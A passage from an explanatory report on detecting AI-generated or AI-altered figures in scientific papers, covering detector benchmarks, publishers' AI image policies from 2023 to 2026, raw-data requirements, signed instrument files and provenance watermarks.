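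| Effort, Google only | 99.7% | 97.6% | 28.4% |
| Effort, OpenAI only | 99.9% | 52.0% | 99.0% |
| Effort, both | 98.3% | 92.6% | 95.8% |
| NPR, Google only | 65.8% | 98.9% | 87.7% |
| NPR, OpenAI only | 81.4% | 51.2% | 97.0% |
| NPR, both | 93.8% | 94.7% | 93.4% |

When trained on fakes made with Google's AI, the nine detectors caught an average of 83.3% of new Google fakes but 48.7% of OpenAI fakes. When trained on OpenAI fakes, they caught an average of 87.5% of new OpenAI fakes but 26.1% of Google fakes.

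Sensitivity alone can be misleading here too. After training on Google's fakes, NPR detects far more of the unfamiliar OpenAI fakes than Effort does, but it also wrongly flags a third of real figures, compared with 0.3% for Effort. If 10 of 1,000 figures were OpenAI fakes, NPR would detect nine of them and wrongly flag about 340 real figures, while Effort would detect about three and wrongly flag about three. Effort would be more useful to an editor, even though it would miss most of the fakes.

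These results are for clean files, and even light compression greatly reduced Effort's accuracy. After training on both generators, Effort averaged 95.6% across real, Google and OpenAI figures. When the researchers saved the test figures as JPEGs at a quality setting of 95, which causes little visible change, the average fell to 71.6%. With added noise it was about 66.7%, almost exactly what a program would score by calling every figure fake, so Effort was probably flagging nearly all the real figures. NPR declined more gradually under JPEG compression, from 94.0% to 87.4% at a setting of 95 and 75.9% at 30.

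The way the researchers prepared the figures may explain part of this fragility. They resized each fake to match its real counterpart but apparently left the real figures at their original size. A detector could score well by recognising signs of resizing rather than signs of AI generation. The researchers did not test resizing separately, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Altered biomedical images

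For *Rescind*, Nandi and Natarajan (2026) assembled the largest of the three collections, with 581,865 images. These include microscopy images, blots and gels, flow cytometry plots (which show measurements of individual cells as dots), and photographs taken without magnification. About 534,000 are synthetic forgeries of three kinds. In the first, ordinary software copied or moved part of an image. In the second, an image generator filled in or replaced part of it. In the third, a generator followed a written instruction suited to the type of image, and another AI model checked whether the result matched. Nandi and Natarajan also removed fakes that a simple detector could easily recognise.

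Integscan is a detector that marks the areas of an image it classifies as altered. Its developers tested it mainly on 17,269 images from real papers, measuring how well it found duplications within an image and between images. The score was a correlation between the detector's output and the truth, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect. For whole images, Integscan scored 0.78 on duplications between images, compared with 0.44 for the best older method, and 0.79 on duplications within an image, compared with 0.57.

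This is a large improvement in finding the older kind of fake, but it is little evidence of how well Integscan would work on images from new generators. Nandi and Natarajan did not report training it on some generators and testing it on another. They did leave one type of image at a time out of the training data. A model trained without flow cytometry plots scored 63 out of 100 for marking the altered areas in them, compared with 79 for a model trained and tested on every type. Part of this gap may be because those plots are harder to analyze.

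Integscan's exact performance is also unclear. One table gives a pixel-level correlation of 0.60 for duplications between images. Another, apparently for the same images, gives a 95% overlap between the marked and the truly duplicated areas, which would normally mean a correlation close to 1. The two tables may use different scoring rules.

Nandi and Natarajan also tested the effects of JPEG compression, blurring, noise, cropping and changes in brightness and contrast. Integscan's scores fell gradually as the changes became stronger, but remained higher than those of the older detectors. They did not test resizing.

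### Why good scores don't carry over

A detector trained on photographs learns what edges, shadows and camera grain usually look like, but scientific images can look different. A blot records where a chemical signal settled on a membrane. Shao and colleagues point out that real blots can have faint bands, blurred edges and very smooth backgrounds, all of which might seem artificial in a photograph. Drawing software fills areas of a diagram with uniform colour and adds sharp text, so even a genuine diagram may contain no camera grain.

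It is hard to predict which way a detector will err on unfamiliar material. The detector Effort wrongly flagged 28.5% of the published blots in Shao's test but none of the real figures in the first *SciFigDetect* test. It missed most of the fakes in both tests. An editor therefore can't use a detector's false-alarm rate on photographs, or even on diagrams, to predict how many real blots it would flag.

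Training a detector on scientific images removes this difficulty, but the detector still depends on the particular generators used to make its training examples. It learns to separate those examples from real images, and the easiest way to do that may be to recognise a quirk of one program. If every fake in the training set has a peak at the same place in its spectrum, the detector may learn only to find that peak. The peak may move or disappear when a company changes how its generator enlarges images.

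Training a detector on images from several generators helps, but mainly with those generators. *SciFigDetect* appeared in April 2026, the same month that OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Images 2.0. A journal that adopted a detector trained on the collection would already have faced fakes from a generator not included in its training data.

### What an editor would need to see

The most useful test would use generators released after the detector was trained. The developers would fix the cut-off in advance and let someone else choose the fakes, as happened when Shao's team tested the two blot detectors. They would have to repeat the test for each important new generator, because last year's result would be little guide to how well the detector works on the latest one.

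The real images used in testing should come from laboratories and journals whose images were not used to develop the detector, and there must be enough of them to measure a low false-alarm rate. If a detector wrongly flags none of *n* real images, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. FatFormer flagged none of 1,654 published blots, so its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.2%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need to test about 3,000 real blots with no false alarms, and as many images of each other type. The developer would also have to show that the detector catches a useful share of fakes at the same cut-off, which FatFormer did not.

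A test should use files like those that journals receive, including cropped, resized and compressed ones, and process real and fake images in the same way. Gosselin, for example, converted the generated blots to PDF to match the published ones and captured both from the screen in the same way. The range of images should also match what the journal publishes. *AEGIS* (2026), another collection of faked academic images, divides its images into 39 subtypes and bases its four kinds of forgery partly on real retractions, which could help developers find where a detector fails.

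Finally, an editor needs a reason for each flag, so that the author can respond to it. An honest author can't tell from a score of 93% what they need to explain. If the detector instead reports a regular pattern typical of enlargement, the author can explain that they enlarged the blot to fit the page, and the editor can check this against the original file.

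## Publishers' rules on AI images, from the 2023 ban to the 2026 revisions

Detectors can't reliably find generated images, so journals also depend on rules about how authors may use AI and what they must disclose. The best-known early rule was a near-total ban that *Nature* announced in 2023. By late 2026, several publishers allowed AI-made diagrams if authors disclosed them, but restricted AI in images that serve as evidence. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, generally refused AI use in both diagrams and evidence images.

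### The 2023 ban and its exceptions

On 7 June 2023, the editors of *Nature* announced that they would not publish images or videos made with generative AI. Artnet News' *Scientific Journal ‘Nature’ Says No to Publishing A.I.-Generated Images and Videos* reports that the editors argued that everyone involved in publishing needs to know where an image came from to verify it, and that image generators don't give access to their sources. They also cited attribution, consent, privacy and copyright. Photographers and artists working for *Nature* now had to confirm that they had not used generative AI. The editors made an exception for articles about AI and accepted text from language models if authors documented it.

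Verification matters most for primary research images, while copyright is a bigger concern for diagrams because a generator may closely imitate an illustrator's work.

Springer Nature had a similar ban for all its journals. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the version of its rules still in use in February 2026, the company explains that it can't permit generated images while the legal questions "remain broadly unresolved". It also mentions research integrity. It allowed three exceptions, all of which needed a clear label:

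- images from agencies that had a contract with Springer Nature and had made the images in a legally acceptable way
- images that an article about AI discussed directly, which editors would review case by case
- images from generative tools built on specific scientific data, if people could attribute the data and check its accuracy

The ban covered photographs, videos, drawings and scientific diagrams, but not tables, flow charts or simple graphs. Authors who used non-generative AI tools to enhance or combine images had to disclose this in the caption, and editors would decide each case.

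*Scientific Reports*, a Springer Nature journal, published the autism figure with the unusable bicycle while this ban was in force. The University of Edinburgh's *Here’s what the publishers exactly said about AI use* (2025) reproduces the ban as it stood in April 2025, seven months before the paper appeared. Even this absurd figure was published, because nobody at the journal applied the ban.

### Elsevier's new rules

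Elsevier, another of the largest publishers, was once just as strict. According to the University of Edinburgh, in April 2025 Elsevier barred authors from using AI to create or alter any image in a manuscript, including by enhancing, hiding, moving, removing or adding a feature. The only exception for figures was AI that formed part of the research method, as in some biomedical imaging.

Elsevier dates its current policy, *Generative AI policies for journals*, to June 2026. Zhang (2026) told authors about the changes on 18 August in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*. Zhang explains that Elsevier now has different rules for different kinds of figure because a conceptual diagram is not the same as an image that represents research evidence.

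Authors may use AI to help make explanatory images such as flow charts, timelines and schematic illustrations. They must check that the content is accurate. In the caption, they must disclose the tool, its version and how they used it. They must also mention this use in a general AI statement in the article.

Authors may use AI to help make charts and other data visualizations only if these come directly from the underlying data. They must use a reproducible method and describe it in the Methods section, along with the name, version and maker of the AI tool.

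Authors may not use AI to create or alter primary research images such as micrographs, western blots, scans or patient photographs. The ban includes adjustments to brightness, contrast or colour balance, for which Elsevier requires "established image processing software".

**Graphical abstracts** are pictures that summarise a paper, usually on its web page. Authors may not make them with general-purpose image generators. Elsevier recommends dedicated illustration tools such as BioRender, which have clearer licensing terms. Because this rule is about licensing rather than evidence, an author could use an AI-made drawing as Figure 1 but not as the graphical abstract.

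Elsevier still exempts AI that is part of the research method, such as AI-assisted imaging, if the authors describe it well enough for others to reproduce it.

The rule on primary research images forbids AI for images of data "that were not directly obtained in the research", which an author could read as permission to use AI to alter data that were directly obtained. But Elsevier's FAQ prohibits using AI to create or alter any primary research image.

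The ban on AI brightness adjustments may seem excessive, but there is a good reason for it. Ordinary software can brighten a picture with one fixed calculation:

new brightness = *a* × old brightness + *b*

If *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 10, every pixel with a brightness of 100 becomes 130, wherever it is in the picture. As long as no pixel reaches pure black or pure white, a reader who knows the two numbers can reverse the change, apart from small rounding errors. A generative editing program may instead redraw the picture, so that two pixels that both started at 100 could end up at 130 and 118, and nobody could recover the original values from the result.

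Elsevier's distinction between AI tools and established software is less clear in practice because Photoshop now includes generative tools. An author who is allowed to adjust brightness in Photoshop could break the rule by using a generative tool in the same program.

Elsevier's old image ban remained in some of its policies after the new rules appeared. The Japanese translation of its journal policy, *生成AIに関するジャーナル向けポリシー*, still had the old ban in Japanese, followed by the new rules in English. An author who read only the Japanese would conclude that AI diagrams were forbidden. The translation also included newer advice on AI agents, which suggests that Elsevier had revised its rules on writing before its rules on images. In August 2026, Elsevier's separate policy for books, *Generative AI Policies for Books and Commissioned Content*, still banned AI-made and AI-altered images. A researcher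 could therefore publish an AI-made diagram in an Elsevier journal but not reuse it in an Elsevier book chapter.

### Springer Nature's green, amber and red framework

Springer Nature also revised its policy in 2026, but it sorted uses of AI by risk instead of introducing separate rules for diagrams and evidence. The text of *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) dates from August, and Research Information covered the launch on 10 September in *Springer Nature launches framework on use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

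Green uses are low-risk, such as polishing language or removing duplicate entries from a dataset. Amber uses may influence the interpretation of the research, such as recommending a statistical test. Authors may use AI in these ways if they check the output and disclose what they did. Red uses, which are forbidden, include fabricating data, handing peer review to a language model and "creating photorealistic images (deepfakes)".

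Springer Nature still bans most AI-made diagrams. Its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*, current in November 2026, answers the question of whether publications may contain generative AI images with "Generally no". It includes scientific diagrams among the images covered and mentions only a limited range of exceptions. An author who read only this framework might think that AI-made diagrams were now allowed, since a diagram of a signalling pathway, for example, is not photorealistic.

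Manusights, which sells manuscript checks, describes the rule differently in two of its guides. The summary for the Nature journals in *Journal AI Policies in 2026* (2026) mentions only photorealistic images. A comparison table in *PLOS ONE's AI Policy* lists *Scientific Reports* and *Nature Communications* as having an AI image ban.

"Photorealistic" is also hard to apply to scientific images. A generated western blot looks like a real recording of a membrane, but many people would not call it a deepfake. The label makes little difference, because an author who presents a generated blot as a result is fabricating data, which is also on the red list.

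Another passage in the same guidance forbids authors to generate or manipulate experimental images with AI unless the publisher explicitly approves. It allows adjustments to brightness or contrast if they don't hide information. Since the passage covers authors' use of generative AI, it seems to allow AI brightness adjustments that Elsevier forbids.

### PLOS, MDPI, JAMA and others

PLOS, a non-profit open-access publisher, has no general ban on AI-made figures. According to Manusights, authors may use AI to prepare figures if they disclose it in the figure legend. The AI content must not misrepresent primary research outputs, introduce invalid content or put personal or sensitive data at risk.

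Manusights reports that MDPI similarly forbids AI images that misrepresent research data and asks authors to declare AI use in both the cover letter and a statement in the article. MDPI published the declared ChatGPT diagrams in *Cancers*, *Molecules* and *Materials*.

The JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA* and other medical journals, updated its guidance in August 2026. *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (Cush, 2026) reports that the guidance forbids clinical images, illustrations, video and audio that authors created or manipulated with AI, unless the AI is part of a disclosed research method. Authors may adjust brightness or contrast uniformly across an image and replace the background with a solid colour. They must name the software and version and keep the unedited original. AI-made charts of results are acceptable if the legend describes how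 the authors made them.

Cush used AI to research and organise that summary, so its exact wording may be imprecise. Manusights, which read JAMA's instructions for authors, confirms the ban on AI clinical images outside a disclosed research design. It is less clear whether the ban covers every illustration. If "clinical" applies to illustrations as well as images, an AI-made diagram of a cell might be acceptable. NISO, a standards organisation for publishers and libraries, reports in *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) that the update also leaves authors responsible for accuracy whether or not they used AI.

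In 2023, the *Science* journals banned AI-generated images and other multimedia unless the editors gave explicit permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*. This lets editors judge each image individually, but authors can't know whether an image will be allowed until they ask.

Elsevier owns Cell Press, the publisher of *Cell*, but Manusights lists Cell Press's AI policy separately. Authors submitting to Cell Press journals therefore can't assume that Elsevier's general rules apply.

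Other publishers have recently moved towards Elsevier's distinction between explanation and evidence. Manusights reports that by November 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had begun to allow limited use of generative AI for illustrations, with a description in the legend, while still banning it for images that represent research data. IOP Publishing, which specialises in physics, now allows AI-made explanatory images. The American Chemical Society forbids authors to create or alter images of research results with AI. It also bans AI images in the small graphics in its tables of contents, which have no captions where authors could disclose the AI use.

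### Three figures under four sets of rules

Suppose a cancer researcher wants to publish three figures in one paper. An image generator drew the first, a diagram of a signalling pathway. The second is a bar chart of tumour weights, plotted with code that ChatGPT wrote. The third is a real micrograph of tumour tissue that the researcher sharpened with an AI tool.

| Publisher | AI-drawn pathway | AI-coded bar chart | AI-sharpened micrograph |
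|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier journals | Yes, with disclosure in the caption and an AI statement | Yes, if the method is reproducible and in the Methods section | No, unless AI is part of a described research method |
| Springer Nature | Generally no | Yes, with disclosure | No, if the tool is generative and the publisher has not approved it |
| PLOS | Yes, if accurate and disclosed | Yes, with disclosure | Only if it does not misrepresent the data |
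| JAMA Network | Unclear | Yes, with a description in the legend | No for a clinical image, unless AI is part of a disclosed research method |

The publishers disagree most about **the pathway diagram**. Elsevier and PLOS would accept it and Springer Nature generally would not, although its accuracy would be the same in any journal. After a rejection from a PLOS journal, an author might have to redraw the diagram before sending the paper to Springer Nature's *Scientific Reports*.

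**The bar chart** is the least controversial, because ChatGPT wrote only the program that drew it. If the untreated tumours weigh 2.0 grams on average and the treated ones 1.2 grams, the second bar should be 60% as high as the first. Anyone with the data can run the program again and check. An image generator might have drawn the bars at the wrong heights. Elsevier requires a reproducible method, which rules out making the chart that way.

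A reproducible chart can still mislead. Suppose each group contains 25 mice and the researcher wants error bars that show how much tumour weight varies. If ChatGPT's program plots the standard error of the mean instead of the standard deviation, the bars will be a fifth as long, because the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of 25. A reader who runs the same program will get the same chart, so someone has to read the code or calculate the error bars independently to find the mistake.

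**The micrograph** is harder to judge because sharpening can mean using a conventional filter or an AI tool. A conventional filter follows a fixed rule to make each pixel differ more from its neighbours. If a pixel has a brightness of 110, its neighbours average 100 and the filter adds half the difference, the pixel becomes 115. An AI sharpener, like AI denoising and upscaling tools, may add detail that the microscope did not record, such as a false edge. Elsevier forbids authors from using such tools to improve the finished picture.

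Springer Nature's rule for an AI sharpening tool depends on whether the tool counts as generative. If it does not, the author must disclose its use in the caption, and an editor decides whether to allow it. Many authors would not know which kind they had used, since a menu may just call the tool "Enhance". PLOS instead considers whether the image misrepresents the research, which requires comparing it with the original.

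Elsevier's exemption for research methods could even allow the same sharpener. A laboratory might process every micrograph with it before measuring anything and describe the tool and its settings in the Methods section. The invented edge would be the same, but readers would know that software might have drawn it and could check whether the laboratory had treated all its samples alike. An author could misuse the exemption by calling a last-minute improvement a "method", but would still have to disclose it.

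### What editors can enforce

For an explanatory image such as the rat figure, accuracy matters more than disclosure, and reviewers can judge accuracy themselves. An editor usually can't prove that someone made a diagram with AI and didn't disclose it, but readers lose little if the diagram is correct.

Editors can check how a bar chart was made by asking for the data and the program that drew it. This takes time, but they don't have to trust the author's account. The check won't reveal invented data, because a program can accurately plot tumour weights that nobody measured.

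The rules on primary research images matter most and are the hardest to enforce, because they depend on the author's honesty unless someone compares the published image with the original file.

Elsevier's 2026 policy explicitly gives editors the right to request unprocessed images when it discusses data visualizations, but not when it discusses primary research images, where they would need it more. The earlier rules warned that staff might use image forensics software on submitted manuscripts. The new image rules omit this warning, though the policy mentions integrity checks elsewhere.

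PLOS published 18,300 articles in *PLOS ONE* alone in 2025, or about 50 a day. According to Manusights, PLOS follows up when editors, reviewers, staff or readers raise concerns about undisclosed AI use, and it may use AI detection tools. If it finds a problem, it can reject or retract the paper, publish an expression of concern or inform the authors' institution.

### How many authors disclose AI use

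Few authors seem to follow disclosure rules. Nair, writing for the author-services company Enago, cites an analysis in which about 70% of journals had an AI policy, but only 76 of 75,000 papers published since 2023 (about 0.1%) explicitly disclosed AI use. If even 3% of those papers, or 2,250, had needed a disclosure, about 97% of the required disclosures would be missing. The figure covers all uses of AI, mostly writing, so the rate for images could be different. Some of the papers also appeared before their journals had a rule.

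Some of these authors may have been unsure when to disclose AI use. Research Information's *Oxford updates AI disclosure guidelines for academic authors* (2026) reports research that found this uncertainty was widespread. Publishers' rules add to the confusion because they differ on where the disclosure should go. Of the 50 policies that Manusights compared, 45 required disclosure. The Methods section was named in 32 policies, the acknowledgements in 19 and a separate AI declaration in 11, and some policies asked for more than one.

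According to Cush, other authors don't disclose their use of AI because they fear that editors will judge the paper more harshly. PLOS tries to prevent this by promising that a disclosure will not count against a paper. Springer Nature can't make the same promise for AI-made diagrams because it generally refuses to publish them. An author who labels such a diagram will probably have to replace it, but may get it published by saying nothing. The ban protects the publisher from copyright disputes, but it also gives authors a reason to hide a harmless use of AI.

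Glynn (2024), who compiled the *Academ-AI* cases, argues that publishers must enforce their rules wherever undeclared AI use is detectable, and calls this the best defence currently available. Enforcement is more practical for leftover chatbot phrases and garbled labels than for a well-made fake micrograph.

A rule can still be useful after someone has discovered an AI edit by other means. Under a clear ban, an editor only has to show that the author used AI on the image, whereas without one the editor might have to show that the author meant to deceive readers. The researchers who published the smoke-inhalation photograph admitted using AI on it when they retracted it. If an author admits nothing, JAMA's requirement to keep the unedited original is more useful than a disclosure form because it gives an editor something to compare with the published picture.

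## Raw files and records of origin

Some researchers who worry about generated images want journals to ask for proof of an image's origin instead of judging the final picture. Jinjin Gu, for example, told Times Higher Education that academics should ask about "positive authentication and provenance". Provenance is the record of where an image came from and what people did to it.

Some schemes depend more on the author's honesty than others. A journal that asks for an uncropped blot has to trust whoever sends it, but a blot imager can certify its files before the author has a chance to change them.

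### What a raw file contains

A blot imager typically records the whole membrane, including the size marker and any extra bands, in up to 65,536 shades of grey. The published version is usually a narrow strip in 256 shades. Bands with raw values of 30,000 and 30,100 both become 117 on the smaller scale. The raw file can also show whether a solid black band overloaded the detector or turned black when the author raised the contrast.

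A microscope's raw file may hold separate colour channels, images at several depths and the true size of each pixel. A camera's raw file keeps the one colour that each point on the sensor measured, before software calculates the other two.

Raw files also contain metadata, such as the date, instrument and exposure time. Two standard formats for metadata are EXIF for digital cameras and OME-XML for microscopes (Jones, 2024, *Feasibility of technical solutions for the detection of falsified images in research*, a report funded by the publishers' association STM).

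An image generator normally produces an ordinary picture. To pass it off as a raw file, a forger would need to add the missing shades, the rest of the membrane, settings that match a real instrument, and realistic noise. In many light detectors, noise grows with the square root of the signal, so a pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies by about 100, and one that collects 100 varies by about 10. A picture that looks grainy may not follow this rule.

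The University of Hamburg (2025) reports that Besford and Faria's team, which invented the nano-cheetos, believes raw files would be much harder to produce with generative AI. The team's survey tested only pictures, so it did not test this belief. A sufficiently skilled person can still fabricate a raw file, since it is a list of numbers. Cytiva, which makes blot imagers, says it can be "extremely challenging" to distinguish a raw image from a manipulated one, though it also offers a remedy.

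Raw files can also be hard for honest people to check, because many open only in software licensed to the instrument. Besford and Faria's team therefore wants someone to develop a program that reads every manufacturer's format.

### Journals that ask for originals

Several publishers already require more than the finished figure. In a post on The Scholarly Kitchen (2025), Jones reports that Wiley journals require uncropped blots as supplementary data and tell authors to keep their own originals for five years. EMBO Press asks for source files from a range of experiments and specifies how to arrange the folders. PLOS asks for all original blots in a single PDF, which authors place in a repository and link to the article. Cell Press requires only that raw images be available on request, according to Bioradiations.

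An uncropped image lets an editor see whether the author cropped out an inconvenient band or joined lanes from different gels. It doesn't prove that the membrane existed, since a forger could generate an image of the whole membrane instead of just a strip. An uncropped image also may not be a raw file. A PDF of full-length blots shows the extra bands but usually loses the finer shades and the instrument's metadata.

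Authors spend the most time supplying raw files, while journals or repositories pay for storage and staff must compare the files. Even an editor who requires original blots warned Jones against creating "huge amounts of bureaucracy". Voluntary sharing was still rare in 2022. Among the 551 papers that Kroon and colleagues checked, 7% of those in neuroscience and 2% of those in cell biology included full-length blots as supplementary information.

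Five years may also be too short to keep the files, since journals had not acted on many of the papers from Bik's survey ten years after she reported them.

### What happened when an editor asked

Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, editor-in-chief of *Molecular Brain*, handled 180 manuscripts between 2017 and September 2019. In a 2020 editorial, *No raw data, no science*, he describes asking for raw data in 41 cases, generally because the results looked "too beautiful to be true". He asked for images of entire blot membranes and the numbers behind the statistics.

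Twenty-one groups withdrew their manuscripts without sending the data. The other 20 resubmitted, and Miyakawa rejected 19 of their manuscripts because the data were insufficient. Nine of those 19 groups had sent partial data or none, and seven had sent data that didn't match the results in their papers. Only one manuscript went to reviewers, and the journal accepted it.

Miyakawa asked only authors whose results already seemed suspicious, so the 98% failure rate doesn't apply to authors in general. Even if every other author had complete data, the 40 failures would amount to 22% of all 180 manuscripts. These failures can't all be counted as fabrication, because Miyakawa asked for exact p-values and statistical corrections in the same message, and some authors may have preferred a less demanding journal. The seven mismatches are stronger evidence for requiring raw data, because an editor who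 saw only the finished figures would probably have missed them.

Other journals later published 14 of the 40 manuscripts. Twelve of these papers appeared in journals that required or recommended sharing raw data with readers on request, so Miyakawa asked their authors for the data behind one figure in each. Ten never replied. One sent a single sample per condition instead of six, and one refused because the data contained new information, although Miyakawa had asked only for images of blot membranes. In these cases, policies on sharing data after publication did very little to make the data available. From March 2020, *Molecular Brain* required authors to deposit their data as a condition of publication, with exceptions for legal or ethical reasons.

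All of this happened before image generators were widely available. An author who had no membrane could withdraw the paper or send something incomplete. Today the author might also generate the missing image, so simply asking for raw files may deter fewer dishonest authors than before.

### The three checks that Luo's team proposes

Luo's team used ChatGPT to reverse the results in blots and tumour photographs, then proposed three checks in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*. Journals would require uncropped originals at submission, such as full-length membranes and time-stamped photographs. Staff would then examine the metadata and immediately flag any file that had lost its record of origin. Finally, reviewers would look for biological inconsistencies instead of traces of editing.

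Metadata checks take little effort and can expose contradictions, such as a photograph dated after the paper was submitted. But ordinary metadata are just text in the file, which anyone can change with common software. Missing metadata are weak evidence of fraud because many programs and websites remove them automatically. According to STM's *Newsroom*, many integrity investigations find critical gaps in the metadata of microscope images. If staff flagged every gap, they would question many honest authors.

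Beta-actin, a common loading control, weighs about 42 kilodaltons, so its band should lie between the 37 and 50 kilodalton markers. A reviewer can check this on a full blot with a visible size marker, but not on a cropped strip without one. A reviewer could also calculate how fast a tumour grew. A tumour that went from 100 to 1,600 cubic millimetres in four days would have doubled in volume every day, which should prompt questions.

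Luo and colleagues write that AI frequently produces such inconsistencies, but they did not measure how often. Their readers had relevant expertise but did no better than guessing. The check may be weakest against a reversed result, because the forger starts with a real blot whose bands are already in the right places, and a drug that raises a protein can be as plausible as one that lowers it.

*Nanomaterials research in the age of AI-generated images* (2025), a Nature Nanotechnology editorial on the nano-cheetos article, says that peer review "was never designed to catch fraudsters". The journal doesn't ask reviewers to check data for manipulation and wants science to remain based on trust. But Miyakawa wants to replace what he calls the "trust-me" system. Luo's third check, whether a result makes biological sense, falls between these positions because reviewers are already expected to judge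 that.

### Archives that authors can't alter

Mike Rossner told Chemistry World that the solution "needs to go much deeper" than publishing raw files with papers. He wants institutions to keep raw data in repositories where nobody can modify or delete them.

In *Improving the integrity of research data*, Ventsel describes an archive of this kind designed by the Francis Crick Institute in London. A researcher who submits a paper to a journal also notifies the institute, whose data integrity team creates a folder. The researcher copies the raw data into it, and the team checks them. The institute then encrypts the data and stores them on tape at another site for 20 years. Nobody can change them, and anyone who needs them has to request a copy. The plan was to test the system with one laboratory and then with at least eight more before the official launch.

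Such an archive proves only that a file has not changed since the institute stored it. At the Crick, the researcher still chooses and uploads the files, perhaps years after the experiment, so an author who had already reversed a blot could archive the altered version. The record would be stronger if the imager copied each file to the archive as soon as it was made, before the author could replace it.

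The institution pays for the storage and staff. It also controls access, so a journal or a reader can't check a file without its cooperation.

### Files that the instrument certifies

An instrument can certify a file with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. SHA-256, the method Cytiva uses, produces a code of 256 binary digits. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, so two different files will practically never share one. Changing a single pixel changes about half the digits.

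A hash isn't enough by itself, as Jones points out, because a forger could calculate one for a fake. The instrument must also sign the hash, which works as follows:

1. The instrument calculates a hash from the image and its metadata.
2. It combines the hash with a private key, a secret number stored in the instrument, to make a signature.
3. The journal receives the file and signature, and calculates the hash again.
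4. Using a public key that matches the private one, the journal checks that the signature belongs to that hash.

If the check succeeds and the private key has stayed secret, the file came from that instrument and nobody has altered it since. Changing a band or a date makes the check fail.

Cytiva's *Image integrity checker* is free software that checks files from two of the company's lines of blot imagers, the Amersham Typhoon and the ImageQuant 800, if the imagers run recent enough control software. It can check whole folders and produce a report for authors to attach to a submission. Cytiva's page mentions only a SHA-256 "fingerprint", which could mean a hash without a signature, but Jones describes the images as digitally signed and says the checker comes with Cytiva's certificates, which hold the public keys. Laboratories pay for the imagers, and Jones names no journal that requires the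 report.

The signature certifies the original file, not the figure in the paper. Cropping or brightening a blot changes the hash, so someone still has to compare the published strip with the signed file. The signed file may also combine several measurements. Cytiva describes a feature that takes several images in succession and averages each pixel. Averaging 16 images reduces random noise to a quarter without adding invented detail. But if a manufacturer built an AI denoiser into an imager and signed its output, the signature would be valid even though the software had partly predicted the pixels.

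Jones interviewed nine people from publishing, research, technology and microscopy companies, and concluded that the technology for a general system already exists. Getting everyone to adopt it is harder. Someone has to run a trusted register of public keys, and manufacturers want a standard before they invest. One company's representative, who had followed community initiatives for 10 or 15 years, said that "still there are no standards". Some researchers build their own instruments, and many older machines will never sign files. Journals that insisted on signatures could shut out poorer laboratories. Jones suggests that repositories could certify images from older machines on upload, though this would be less secure.

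In March 2025, Jones was still looking for partners and money for a pilot. STM discontinued its *Image Integrity Working Group* in March 2026, according to its page on the group. The group mainly dealt with detection software, so its closure doesn't show that the pilot has failed.

Until most instruments sign their files, a missing signature will be weak evidence that an image is fake. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images are fake and none of those 10 has a valid signature. If instruments sign 20% of the real images, 802 images will lack a signature, and only 1.2% of those will be fake. If instruments sign 95% of the real images, about 60 will lack a signature, and 17% of those will be fake.

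### Content Credentials and watermarks

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, has developed a standard for signed records, called Content Credentials, that can follow an image through later edits. According to the Office of Research Integrity's *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance*, these records can show who made or changed a file, when, with which device or program, and what they changed. A complete record from microscope to journal would let an editor see each step between the measurement and the figure.

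Every program that handles an image has to preserve its record of origin. Todd Carpenter illustrated a post about C2PA on The Scholarly Kitchen (2025) with an image that had Content Credentials, and found after publication that the blog's software had removed them. Photoshop can add to the record, but users have to switch the feature on.

What a credential can show also depends on who signed first. Adobe lets people upload existing photographs and apply credentials to them, which may show who vouched for a picture and when, but not that a camera took it. Even a real camera's signature doesn't rule out that the camera photographed another image. The record can also show that someone edited a picture, but not whether the edit was legitimate.

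The Office of Research Integrity advises researchers to ask journals whether their submission systems check provenance, which suggests these checks are not yet standard. The C2PA viewer is free, so most of the expense would come from changing instruments and publishing software.

Generator watermarks mark the artificial images instead of the real ones. Google's SynthID hides a signal in the pixels, so it can survive when a program removes the metadata. OpenAI announced on 19 May 2026, in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, that it was adding SynthID to its images, which already had Content Credentials. Luo's team had made its altered images on 29 April, so they may not contain this watermark, although OpenAI's documentation for that generator had already mentioned an invisible one.

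OpenAI also released a public tool that checks for both marks, and in July it let developers build the check into their own software. A journal could therefore test every submitted figure automatically. It would only have to add the check, since the AI companies pay for the watermarking.

A positive result is good evidence that an image came from OpenAI's tools, but OpenAI warns that it doesn't show who made the image or why. An author who used ChatGPT only to tidy the labels on a real micrograph could get the same result as one who fabricated the micrograph. A negative result proves almost nothing, because the image could come from another company's generator or have lost its marks. The Office of Research Integrity says that SynthID withstands most cropping, resizing and heavy compression, but OpenAI says these changes can degrade a watermark. Neither gives a failure rate for scientific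 figures, which authors routinely shrink and combine.

A forger also has a reason to remove a watermark, while an honest author has a reason to preserve a signature.

### One blot from the instrument to the journal

Suppose a researcher runs a western blot and photographs the membrane in an imager. The file goes to a shared folder, and the researcher later crops it for a figure and submits the paper. The journal checks the figure, then compresses it for publication.

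A false image could enter a paper at several points. Someone might load or label the wrong sample before the imager records anything. The author might generate a blot without doing the experiment, or do the experiment but reverse the result before handing over the file. The author might also hand over the original but publish an altered figure. The table shows which schemes would expose each problem.

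| Scheme | Wrong sample | Blot generated without an experiment | Result reversed before the file is handed over | Figure doesn't match the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncropped original | No | Only if the full membrane looks wrong | Only if the full membrane looks wrong | Yes, if someone compares them |
| Metadata check | No | Only if metadata are missing or contradictory | Only if metadata are missing or contradictory | No |
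| Archive filled by the author | No | No | No | Yes, if someone retrieves the original |
| Archive filled by the imager | No | Yes, if someone looks for the original | Yes, if someone retrieves the original | Yes, if someone retrieves the original |
| File signed by the imager | No | Yes, if the journal requires a signature | Yes, if the journal requires a signature | Yes, if someone compares them |
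| Generator watermark | No | Only if the mark is present and readable | Only if the mark is present and readable | Only if AI made the change and the mark is readable |

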